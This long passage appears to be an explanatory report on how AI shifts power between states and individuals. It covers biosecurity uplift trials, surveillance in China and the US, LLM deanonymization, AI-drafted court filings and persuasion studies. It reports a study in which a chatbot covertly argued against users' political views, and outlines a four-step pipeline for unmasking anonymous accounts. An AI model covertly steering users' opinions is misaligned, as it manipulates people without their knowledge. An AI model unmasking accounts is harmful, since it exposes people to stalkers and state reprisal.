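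The effect is much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 beginners answered questions and completed digital tasks relevant to biological security. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Many participants already had a scientific background and could program, so the result may not apply to everyone.

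UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI also helped non-experts plan laboratory work. Their odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus were 4.7 times those of people using only the internet. Odds are different from probabilities, so this doesn't mean that success was almost five times more likely, although Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes it that way. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the AI group would have.

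Transformer also quotes AISI as finding in internal studies that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. That is compatible with the larger trial, in which a few beginners succeeded with AI and about as many without it. AISI said it hoped to publish more of its laboratory results, which would help show how much AI contributed to the novices' success.

### Why good answers don't guarantee a working experiment

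By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. But a test question describes what happened and often includes the detail that matters, which a beginner in a lab may not notice or may describe wrongly.

Laboratory work also requires many steps to succeed in sequence. If a project has five stages and a beginner has a 50% chance of completing each, the chance of finishing all five is about 3%. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 60%, the chance of finishing more than doubles but is still only about 8%. In a group of 77 people, that would mean about six successes instead of two, a difference that luck could easily hide.

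Some skills are also hard to put into words. People in both groups of the 153-person trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. Models often recommended the wrong materials for one core task. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

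Automation could remove part of this obstacle. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote instructions for joining pieces of DNA, and a laboratory robot carried them out successfully. If robots did this work, access to them would matter more than manual skill. Universities and companies are more likely than individuals to own such robots, although a laboratory that accepts remote orders could give outsiders access.

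### What AI companies conclude

OpenAI and Anthropic both take precautions in case their best models can help beginners make known biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "High" for biological and chemical risk, which means it might give a beginner meaningful help with a known threat. The model did not reach "Critical", the level at which it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole process without human involvement.

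GPT-6 Astra scored 56% on virology troubleshooting questions, where experts averaged 22%. But it scored 41% on questions about errors in published laboratory methods, below the 54% that OpenAI treated as strong expert performance. OpenAI thinks that learning hands-on laboratory skills is one of the main obstacles for beginners, and says further laboratory trials could change its rating.

Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1. The company treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, though it says this is hard to establish. It judges that the model can't replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Biology experts who tested the model gave it a median usefulness score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge.

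The model sometimes made errors of scale or presented guesses as facts. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others included them in their plans. Experts may therefore get more usable help from the model than beginners, even if beginners' test scores improve more. States and large organisations employ most of these experts.

A new open-weight model adds to the risk only if it helps people more than the models they can already download. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which beginners spent five hours planning how to reconstruct a virus, using either an early version of Beam or the open-weight model Kimi K3. The trial was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work. Reflection has since begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

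These assessments come from companies that sell or release the models, but they don't simply play down the danger. A "High" rating commits OpenAI to costly safeguards. The companies can't yet show how often a beginner with a late-2026 model would succeed at laboratory work. The 153-person trial used models more than a year older, so it can't rule out a larger benefit from newer ones.

### Destroying and controlling

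A group that can blow up a power station may still be unable to run a town, which takes people who turn up every day to settle disputes, guard roads and collect money. Drones help a group reach a target, but destroying it doesn't give the group control of the territory.

HTS did gain control of a country when it led the offensive that overthrew Syria's government in December 2024, but by then it had thousands of fighters and years of experience running an administration in the province of Idlib. Its drones strengthened an organisation that could already hold territory. Ukraine's strike on the Russian bombers, by contrast, destroyed valuable aircraft but changed nothing on the front line, by The New Atlantis' own account.

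An attacker can sometimes control people by threatening to use destructive force. A cartel whose drones can bomb any shop in a city may be able to make shopkeepers pay without posting a gunman outside each one. It still has to know who has paid, punish those who haven't and keep rivals from collecting the same money. AI could keep the accounts and guide the drones, which would let a smaller gang extort more people. But one person extorting a whole city would have to stay hidden from the police while dealing with thousands of victims.

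Biological weapons offer even less control, because a contagious disease can spread to the attacker's own supporters. Kempkey and colleagues point out that groups with close ties to a local population have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing, since they need recruits, money and legitimacy. Someone acting alone may have no such ties, so the people with the least chance of governing may also have the least reason to hold back.

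If small groups drove a government out of a region, another armed organisation would probably take its place. The New Atlantis suggests companies backed by major powers, or warlords with drones and local support. Its model for the companies is the Hudson's Bay Company, which raised militias and enforced laws in North America under authority from the British Empire. In either case, residents would still live under an armed organisation they might be unable to restrain.

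## Surveillance and access to data

A police force and the people it watches can download the same AI model, but the police can also give it tax records, passport photos and footage from thousands of street cameras. AI has made it far cheaper to search and interpret such records. It has done less to improve bad records or to help officers physically reach a suspect.

### From a camera to an arrest

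A government that wants to find the organisers of an unauthorised march first has to gather data, such as video of the crowd and messages sent that day. It then links the data to names, interprets it to work out who was leading, and ranks people by how dangerous they seem. Finally, officers have to question or arrest someone.

AI has most changed how surveillance data is interpreted. Security staff used to spend hours going through footage, but the Chinese camera maker Hikvision (2025) says its recorder can now find the right clip within seconds from a written description. An operator can type "woman in a red hat", according to Nasha Niva, a Belarusian news site that summarised a Financial Times investigation. AI has also made it easier to link data to people, first through facial recognition and now through language models that can match people by what they write.

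Collecting data on people was already cheap, since phones and cameras record them all day, and AI has made it slightly cheaper. Hikvision (2026) says its AI compression reduces the storage that video needs by 30–50% on average, though this is a vendor's claim about its own products.

A computer can rank people in seconds, but ranking them correctly is much harder. AI has changed arrests the least. In the Chinese city of Wuxi, police robots tell riders to wear helmets and robotic dogs help with bomb disposal, according to *AI-empowered safety* (2026) in the state magazine Beijing Review. The robots report incidents to a command centre, where people decide what to do.

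### What it costs to read everyone's messages

If each person in a country of 50 million produced 10,000 tokens of text a day, the country would produce 500 billion tokens a day. Ten thousand tokens is about 7,500 words, a generous estimate that could cover messages, posts and transcribed calls.

In AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, GLM-5.2 cost $46 per 100 million tokens. As a rough estimate, reading everything at that rate would cost $230,000 a day, or about $84 million a year. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's rate of $1.19 per 100 million tokens, it would cost about $2 million a year.

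Reading new messages would probably cost more, because hacking agents reread the same text many times and suppliers often charge less for repeated text. But even at ten times the GLM-5.2 price, it would cost about $17 per person per year. Human readers working at 250 words a minute would need half an hour for each person's daily text, so the government would have to employ more than three million of them full time.

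Many governments could afford this. Getting hold of the messages, and knowing what to do with the results, would be harder.

### Half a million innocent suspects

Suppose 500 people in a population of 50 million are planning violence, and an AI model flags 99% of them and 1% of everyone else. The police get a list of 495 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people, so only about one name in a thousand is a threat. Checking each name for two hours would take about a million hours, a year's work for about 600 officers.

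The police could demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone, but then they would miss more plotters. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this tradeoff the autocrat's "calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI can't remove it, because genuine dissidents are so rare.

When a model searches a population for people planning violence, the number of false alarms depends on its error rate. In a population of 50 million, a model that wrongly flagged one person in 100 would list about 500,000 innocent people. If it wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, it would list about 500, and if it also found 500 real plotters, they would make up half the names. It is unclear whether any model can be that accurate. Developers can improve facial recognition by checking whether each match was right, but they have few past cases from which to learn who will turn violent,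 and some future attackers haven't yet decided to act.

A second check would help if it made different mistakes from the first. With the same 1% error rate, it would cut the number of innocent people flagged from 500,000 to 5,000. But a second model that read the same messages would probably wrongly flag many of the same jokes and song lyrics.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the police do next. According to Beijing Review, China's fraud-detection models send leads to local police, who can warn people before they transfer money. A mistake may lead only to an unnecessary phone call. Some governments also benefit from frightening innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people censor themselves because they believe the state sees everything, whether or not it does.

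### Facial recognition and protest in China

The strongest statistical evidence on whether AI surveillance reduces protest predates today's language models. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019 with news coverage of 9,267 events of political unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. These events included demands and threats as well as protests.

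When unrest rose in a Chinese prefecture (an administrative area below a province), its police bought more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, was followed by an increase in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both. Beraja and colleagues therefore also looked only at the variation in unrest that came from local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in the country, and got a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

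The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks. Automation had begun to reduce the number of people a government needs for this kind of control, though the police still needed many officers.

Troubled areas bought more AI, so comparing protests in areas with and without it could make the technology look as if it caused unrest. To find out whether AI reduced protest, Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that usually favoured protest had a weaker effect where the police already owned more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect by about a quarter, and more AI together with more cameras cut it by half.

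Cameras alone didn't reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. This suggests that the effect came from police use of facial recognition rather than from a local government's wealth or general enthusiasm for technology. Although nobody controlled the weather, the purchases were deliberate, so other changes in police tactics could explain part of the result. Some versions of the main estimate were also only weakly significant.

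The purchases also helped the companies. A firm whose first police contract followed unrest had produced about 10 more software products within two years of the contract, an increase of 49%. Some of these products were for commercial customers, so police spending on political control helped fund commercial innovation.

### What Chinese police have bought since

There is more recent evidence of what Chinese authorities are buying, but little evidence of how much protest it prevents. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* reports that local authorities are adding AI to millions of old cameras, following a 2024 directive issued after violent attacks. The older systems mainly identified people after an incident, while the new ones also look for suspicious behaviour and, Nasha Niva reports, can warn of large unauthorised gatherings.

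*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) quotes a purchasing document from Zhangjiang, part of Shanghai, for a platform that would "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms". The platform would send the alarms to the district's "City Brain", a system that combines data from many sensors and agencies. The same platform would detect illegally parked cars and unlicensed street vendors, so a tool for routine city management could also give early warning of a protest. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said in February 2025 that they were using DeepSeek to analyse suspects' movements.

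AI also ranks people after an arrest. Shanghai's 206 System, launched in 2019, combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. It uses more than 50 factors, including occupation, assets and credit history, to help officials decide whether to detain a suspect. Prosecutors tell defendants what the system recommended but do not fully explain how it works, which makes an error very hard to challenge.

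Chinese surveillance extends beyond Shanghai. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) finds the same system of surveillance and control in Tibet, the Uyghur region, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The evidence comes from more than 300,000 government and company procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Commercial language models are often poor at Uyghur and Tibetan because such small markets offer little profit, but Ryan and colleagues found that the Chinese state is paying for models in these languages to monitor what people say in them.

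China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a Chongqing university's patent for a system to assess petitioners, people seeking redress, often for wrongs by local officials. The system would treat someone as high risk for being homeless, lacking steady work for over a year, or staying indoors for a week. Such rules would flag many people who are merely poor or ill. It isn't clear how many patented systems like this one the police will use.

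Zhang (2026) reports in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* that equipment makers at a Beijing police exhibition claimed their cameras could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". A camera that can't do this could still do harm if an interrogator believes its readings.

Many Chinese systems also depend on people. Several of the patents describe systems that use reports from grid workers, who are usually paid to monitor an assigned neighbourhood and record incidents in an app. AI does much of the online censorship, but Ryan and colleagues found from more than 100 job advertisements that companies still hire people to make cultural and political judgements.

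### Immigration enforcement in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses ELITE, an app that the data-analysis company Palantir built to help the agency find immigrants. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires for the app, and that ICE gave new employees access before they had passed background checks.

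ICE has also sought data that other parts of government collected for different reasons. *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026) reports that ICE's records describe mass analysis of voter data, investigations of nonprofit organisations and plans to load voter data into ELITE. People who registered to vote may not have expected an immigration agency to search their records.

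The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has collected voter records from at least 47 states, according to *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter critical of these programmes (Paro, 2026). On 9 October 2026 a court blocked the government from running state voter rolls through federal databases. The Justice Department asked to continue, and voting and privacy groups sued to have the collected records deleted.

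Even with these tools, ICE wants more people to interpret the data. Paro reports that the agency is planning a $100 million programme to place 142 intelligence analysts in Washington and more than two dozen other cities.

### One protester and a million protesters

Iran used AI against a much more common form of disobedience. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed street cameras to detect women who weren't covering their hair as the law required. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that women kept defying the rule. In January 2026, millions of people joined the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

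The cameras could identify people, but the government couldn't arrest millions of them. A lone protester is in a much weaker position. In 2019 the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after a one-man demonstration. The Chinese case falls between these two. Facial recognition reduced ordinary local unrest there, but nothing in the study implies that it could stop a national uprising.

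Surveillance may help a government most by stopping a few early protesters from becoming a crowd, but it can also make people angrier. In 2022, officials in China's Henan province reportedly used the country's pandemic-tracking app to stop customers of failing banks from travelling to protest. They turned the customers' health codes red, as if they were an infection risk. Later that year, frustration with arbitrary pandemic controls helped bring protesters out in several Chinese cities.

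### Records that only governments can get

An individual can search public websites and buy some personal data. A government can do both and can also require people to register their identity, report their income and show a passport at the border. It can order a phone company to reveal whom someone called and where the phone was. AI makes these records more useful by combining them, and an investigator no longer needs to know in advance which file matters.

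Conversations with chatbots are a newer source of data. People tell chatbots about their health, their fears and sometimes their crimes, and the company running the model may keep a copy. In October 2025, US prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that became the deadly Palisades fire in Los Angeles. Their complaint cited a question he had asked ChatGPT about being at fault for a fire caused by cigarettes. Earlier that year, a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI had ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, so users can't be sure that a conversation they delete is gone.

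Laws limit this access where governments obey them, as the voter-roll ruling shows. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in Glukhin's favour in 2023, but Russia had already stopped recognising the court. Companies can also sometimes refuse, as Anthropic did over mass surveillance of Americans.

Bad data is a harder limit to overcome. Local officials may hide unrest to look competent or exaggerate it to look vigilant, much as Soviet factory managers misled planners. In Xinjiang, an early version of the police's central surveillance software wrongly classified some people as high risk. Ryan and colleagues write that officers had orders to follow the software without question.

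Agencies also keep data from each other. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) studied about 76,000 Chinese procurement notices and found that coordination between the systems was "partial at best". China had been trying to fix this since at least 2017, when a "smart policing" campaign pushed provincial police to combine their databases, according to netaskari's *Smart Policing with Chinese Characters*. The problem remained in November 2026. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Rinaldi and Mei, 2026) describes AI as a way to work around a security bureaucracy that Xi Jinping controls politically but hasn't unified.

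AI could make that workaround effective, since a language model can read records in different formats without anyone first redesigning the databases. Separate databases waste officials' time, but they also stop one official from seeing everything about a person. The Henan officials could block protesters so easily because a single app controlled where people could go.

### Unmasking anonymous accounts

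Someone who posts under a false name leaves clues to their identity, such as a former employer, a home town or a favourite film. A skilled investigator could always piece these together, but it took hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could do the same work.

In one study, researchers selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for almost all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These people hadn't been trying to hide, so most anonymous accounts would be harder to identify.

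Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on partly redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, in which an AI model asked scientists about their work. As far as the researchers could check, the agent correctly identified 9 of the 33 scientists they tried and probably misidentified 2 others. Removing a name from a chat log may therefore not make it anonymous.

A further experiment started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The method had four steps:

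1. A language model summarised the personal details in each account's posts.
2. A search program found the 100 accounts most similar to each LinkedIn profile.
3. A cheaper model compared the 100 candidates and chose the likeliest match, or none.
4. A stronger model checked that one match and rated its confidence in it, and the researchers discarded the weaker matches.

When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the answers were correct, the method found 45% of the people. An older technique that compared lists of traits, such as employers and cities, found 0.1%. People who reveal more are easier to find. In a test on Reddit film forums, the researchers split each person's posts into two accounts and tried to match them. With 90% of the answers correct, they matched 3% of people whose two accounts mentioned one film in common and 48% of those with at least ten.

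Rare targets were less of a problem here than in the search for violent plotters. In another Reddit test, the researchers estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the method could find about 9% of the matches, with 90% of its answers correct. A program that matches identities has something definite to compare and can leave an account unmatched, while a program that predicts violence often has no clear pattern to match and no quick way to check its predictions.

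### Who gains from unmasking

Lermen and colleagues list companies, scammers, stalkers and governments pursuing dissidents among those who might use this ability to unmask accounts. At $1 to $4 per account, a government could try to unmask 50 million accounts for $50 million to $200 million. A stalker can't afford that but needs to find only one person.

Stalkers and other private harassers probably gain more than governments from AI that can unmask anonymous accounts, relative to what each could do before. They can't order a website to reveal a user's name, and few could hire an investigator. A government can often get the name more easily from the website or the phone company. Unmasking helps it most with accounts on foreign platforms that ignore its orders, such as those belonging to exiles who still have family at home.

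Once AI has identified someone, a government can do more with the name than private individuals can. It can detain the person, threaten their relatives, and check a doubtful match against phone and travel records. An online mob usually can't check a match this way, so it may harass someone the AI has misidentified. A dissident may have more to fear from the state, but someone hiding from a violent former partner may have more to fear from a private individual.

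AI companies could try to block this use, and some of the attempts on the scientists failed because the model refused. Lermen and colleagues doubt that blocking will work well, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching. People can also avoid a company's checks by using an open-weight model.

### Hiding from officials and identifying them

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message. In the country of 50 million, it could prevent the government from reading most private messages, however little AI cost. It usually doesn't hide who contacted whom or when, and police who unlock a phone can read the messages on it.

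Running a model on one's own computer keeps questions out of a company's logs, but the models that fit on a consumer graphics card are up to a year behind the frontier. AI can also rewrite a post to remove identifying details, though Lermen and colleagues point to research in which people could still be identified from the remaining context.

Low-tech methods also make surveillance harder. Protesters in Hong Kong used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras. When people change their slang or move to private chats, a model trained on their old behaviour becomes less reliable. Newer language models may adapt faster than older filters because they can interpret unfamiliar phrases from context, so coded language will probably protect people for less time than it used to.

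People can also use data against officials. In December 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners named Russian security officers who had followed the opposition politician Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. They used phone and travel records, some from Russia's black market in personal data. A large government database exposes the state to this risk because one corrupt clerk can sell its contents.

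AI also makes it easier to identify officials from pictures. Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands, told Politico in August 2025 that volunteers had named at least 20 masked ICE officers. They had used AI to reconstruct the hidden parts of the officers' faces and searched for similar photos online. A reconstructed face is partly a guess, so this method can misidentify people and expose them to harassment.

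Naming an officer can help a court or a newspaper hold that officer to account, though it doesn't stop an arrest. People who watch officials can end up in government records themselves. Court documents from a Maine lawsuit over the observation of ICE show how the agency's data on a person can reach officers who screen travellers at the border, according to Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*.

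## Paperwork, persuasion and the speed of adoption

Most people deal with the state when they claim a benefit, appeal a parking fine or object to a neighbour's building plans. Governments have often limited such requests by making them tedious or difficult to write. AI removes much of that effort for the person writing, but it has so far done less for the official who has to check and answer the request.

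### Going to court without a lawyer

Some of the best data on AI-assisted paperwork come from American federal courts. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million civil cases filed between fiscal years 2008 and 2025, excluding petitions from prisoners. Plaintiffs without a lawyer filed 11.3% of the cases before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and 16.9% afterwards, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Their average number of filings per quarter rose by 55%, while filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell by only 3%.

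Because something other than AI might have led more people to sue, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, compared other litigants with prisoners, who generally have much less access to chatbots. Across 89 federal districts, the share of cases without a lawyer rose 6.6 percentage points more among other litigants than among prisoners, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier upward trend. The comparison is imperfect because most prisoners already represented themselves, so their share had little room to rise. But the increase was especially large in several types of case that need a lot of drafting, which also suggests that AI contributed.

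Zhang and colleagues model the choice between suing alone, hiring a lawyer and giving up. Suppose people win 10% of the time alone and 40% with a lawyer. Drafting a case takes $2,000 worth of effort, and a lawyer costs $15,000. People with claims worth between $20,000 and about $43,000 will then sue alone, and people with smaller claims will give up. If AI cuts the drafting effort to $500, the range for suing alone widens to between $5,000 and about $48,000. Most of the change is at the lower end, among people who would otherwise have given up. This fits the small fall in cases with lawyers. Household spending on legal services has also stayed above its pre-pandemic trend.

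More people are getting into court, but AI doesn't seem to help them win. Cohen-Sasson looked at complaints filed by people without lawyers and used writing style to flag those that AI had probably helped draft. The flagged complaints cited more law than the rest, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. The plaintiffs who filed them also won no more often.

AI may have made some complaints worse, for instance by inventing precedents. Easier drafting could also raise the dismissal rate by making weaker cases worth filing. In the example, someone with a $20,000 claim needed at least a 10% chance of winning to justify the effort, and now needs only 2.5%. The flagged complaints were more likely to come from first-time filers, so the increase didn't come entirely from habitual litigants.

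### More letters, and longer ones

Other public bodies report similar pressure. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) documents 84 surges in demand, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Other surges involved objections to Dutch property valuations, responses to British planning consultations and public comments on Japan's energy plan. In 87% of cases, people used AI only to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves.

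Schmitz and colleagues looked for surges that someone had already blamed on AI, and they don't claim to have measured its effect. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen British bodies that investigate complaints. Their caseloads had grown, but none seemed to have formally analysed AI's role.

Complaints and information requests have risen much more at some public bodies than at others. Complaints to Britain's Housing Ombudsman grew from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to Sizov (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Transport for London received 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above its previous peak.

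The length of complaints may be the bigger problem. An association of local government lawyers says most complaints have become ten times as long, according to a Guardian report summarised by the Chinese outlet Phoenix Technology (2026). The longest known one ran to about 200 pages. Some letters cite foreign court rulings that don't apply in Britain. Officials still have to work out whether a complaint contains a real grievance because, as Local Government Lawyer explains, public bodies have legal duties to consider and answer what people send them.

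The two kinds of growth multiply each other. Suppose an office has 2,200 staff hours a month and each request takes two hours. It can answer 1,100 requests a month.

| Situation | Requests per month | Hours per request | Requests answered per month | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 | None |
| More requests | 1,300 | 2 | 1,100 | 2,400 |
| Longer requests | 1,000 | 3 | 733 | 3,200 |
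| Both | 1,300 | 3 | 733 | 6,800 |

In the last case, the office would need more than nine months to clear the backlog even if no new requests arrived. To keep up without hiring, it would have to cut the time per request from three hours to about 1.7.

### How courts and agencies respond

Governments had responded in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly with small measures. In 25% of cases they introduced their own AI tools, such as software that sorts planning comments by sentiment or detects fake medical certificates in Brazilian disability claims. In 17% they made applying harder. Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for information requests.

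Some British bodies have capped the length of complaints or required people to use a fixed form. Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. In *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates information rights, offers wording for public bodies' websites that asks people to check AI-drafted requests before sending them. The central government has also unveiled two AI tools to speed up planning applications in England (Eichler, 2026, *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled*).

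Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to stop most floods, and they describe the strain so far as moderate. A government doesn't need better AI than the public to protect its offices, because it can charge a fee or require people to come in person. Hammond's prediction that AI-assisted lawsuits would overwhelm the courts could still come true, but it depends on governments leaving their rules unchanged.

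These barriers mostly hurt people who already struggled with forms and fees, including some people AI had just helped to apply. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) warns against thoughtlessly recreating the old difficulties, and recommends replacing individual requests with shared benefits. A council could, for example, publish information that many people keep requesting. That would take more planning than a fee, which an office can introduce during a surge in requests.

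### Who adopts AI first

By May 2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, 63% of people in Britain had used it or a competitor. *Drowning in slop* (Freedman, 2026) reports that only 9% of British households had internet access five years after the World Wide Web opened to the public. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since trying a chatbot once takes much less commitment than paying for an internet connection, but they still support Karpathy's claim that language models reached ordinary people unusually early.

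Government adoption is harder to measure with a single percentage, because an agency with one small trial and an agency that automates most of its work would both count as users. Most of the government tools that Schmitz and colleagues studied handled only one step of a process. Laws often prevent software from making the final decision, and larger changes can require new legislation or cooperation between agencies. Karpathy seems to be right that individuals adopt AI faster than these ordinary government offices do.

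He is less right about security agencies. American defence and intelligence agencies were using Claude in 2024, and government partners got access to Mythos Preview before the public. The state adopts AI unevenly, so a citizen may have better tools than the benefits office but worse ones than the intelligence agencies.

Adopting AI early also doesn't guarantee the largest gain. Zhang and colleagues found that American law firms with lower revenue per lawyer reported using AI more thoroughly, perhaps partly because clients restrict its use on their most important cases. Yet the largest firms' revenue grew 13% in 2025, while their billable hours barely changed. In an October 2026 test of demanding legal work, the best AI model fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks, so clients still had reason to pay for experts. Governments could likewise adopt AI late and keep their advantage wherever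 people still need an official decision.

### Safer governments or quieter ones

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) found that more capable governments have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. More careful use of AI might reduce failures, but the study measures only those that were publicly recorded. It compares each of ten democracies with itself over time, from 2016 to 2024, and measures state capacity by a United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1. A rise of 0.1 on the index was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that a database of AI incidents recorded any failure in that country the following year.

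The evidence is weak. The analysis has only 80 observations, and its main result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A second version meets that standard but relies on just six countries. Online services are also only one part of state capacity, and the database includes failures by companies as well as governments.

Even a much stronger correlation couldn't show that capable states are safer, because the database relies on public reports. A government that prevents failures looks the same in the data as one that keeps them out of the news. Niu points to Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, and to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Both countries ranked very high for digital government, and in both the harm built up for a long time before it became a political crisis.

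Complaints can bring such failures to light, but an agency that receives thousands of long AI-written letters may miss the few that reveal a serious fault in its own software. Using AI to summarise the letters could help it find them, but what senior officials see would then depend on the summaries. Niu compares this with imperial China, where eunuchs who carried documents to the Tang emperors gained power by choosing which documents arrived first. If AI summaries obscure failures in the same way, the state could become harder to hold to account without becoming any better at its work.

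### AI against professional persuaders

Someone who writes to a council can usually expect an official to read the letter, but a persuasive argument meant to change public opinion is useful only if people will listen to it.

AI is now very good at persuasive argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy position before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI model. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes.

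| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion also depended more on the number of factual claims than on whether they were true, and people were poor at noticing false ones.

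In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase achieved by professional canvassers.

Most of the effect on opinion faded. Among people recontacted five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision made roughly four and a half months later. Participants were also paid, and conversations about policy typically lasted around 14 minutes, which is a lot to expect from someone who receives an unwanted political message.

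### Getting people to listen

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

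The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

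Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. People in the covert group who encountered the argument moved by an estimated 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after the open conversation. A passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. The covert group was also somewhat more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

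A small effect can still matter to someone with a huge audience. If a company with 100 million users moved opinion by 1 point, it would change a million people's positions. A campaigner whose open conversations each had a 21-point effect would have to persuade about 4.8 million people to take part to match that. An individual can easily get AI to write the arguments, but finding millions of willing listeners is much harder.

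### What Russian and Iranian operatives still needed

States have the same problem when they try to persuade foreigners. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two covert campaigns that had used ChatGPT. In one, Russian operatives set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently didn't know who they were working for. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the operatives used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which spread widely enough to draw official denials. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that they also used it to update their bosses.

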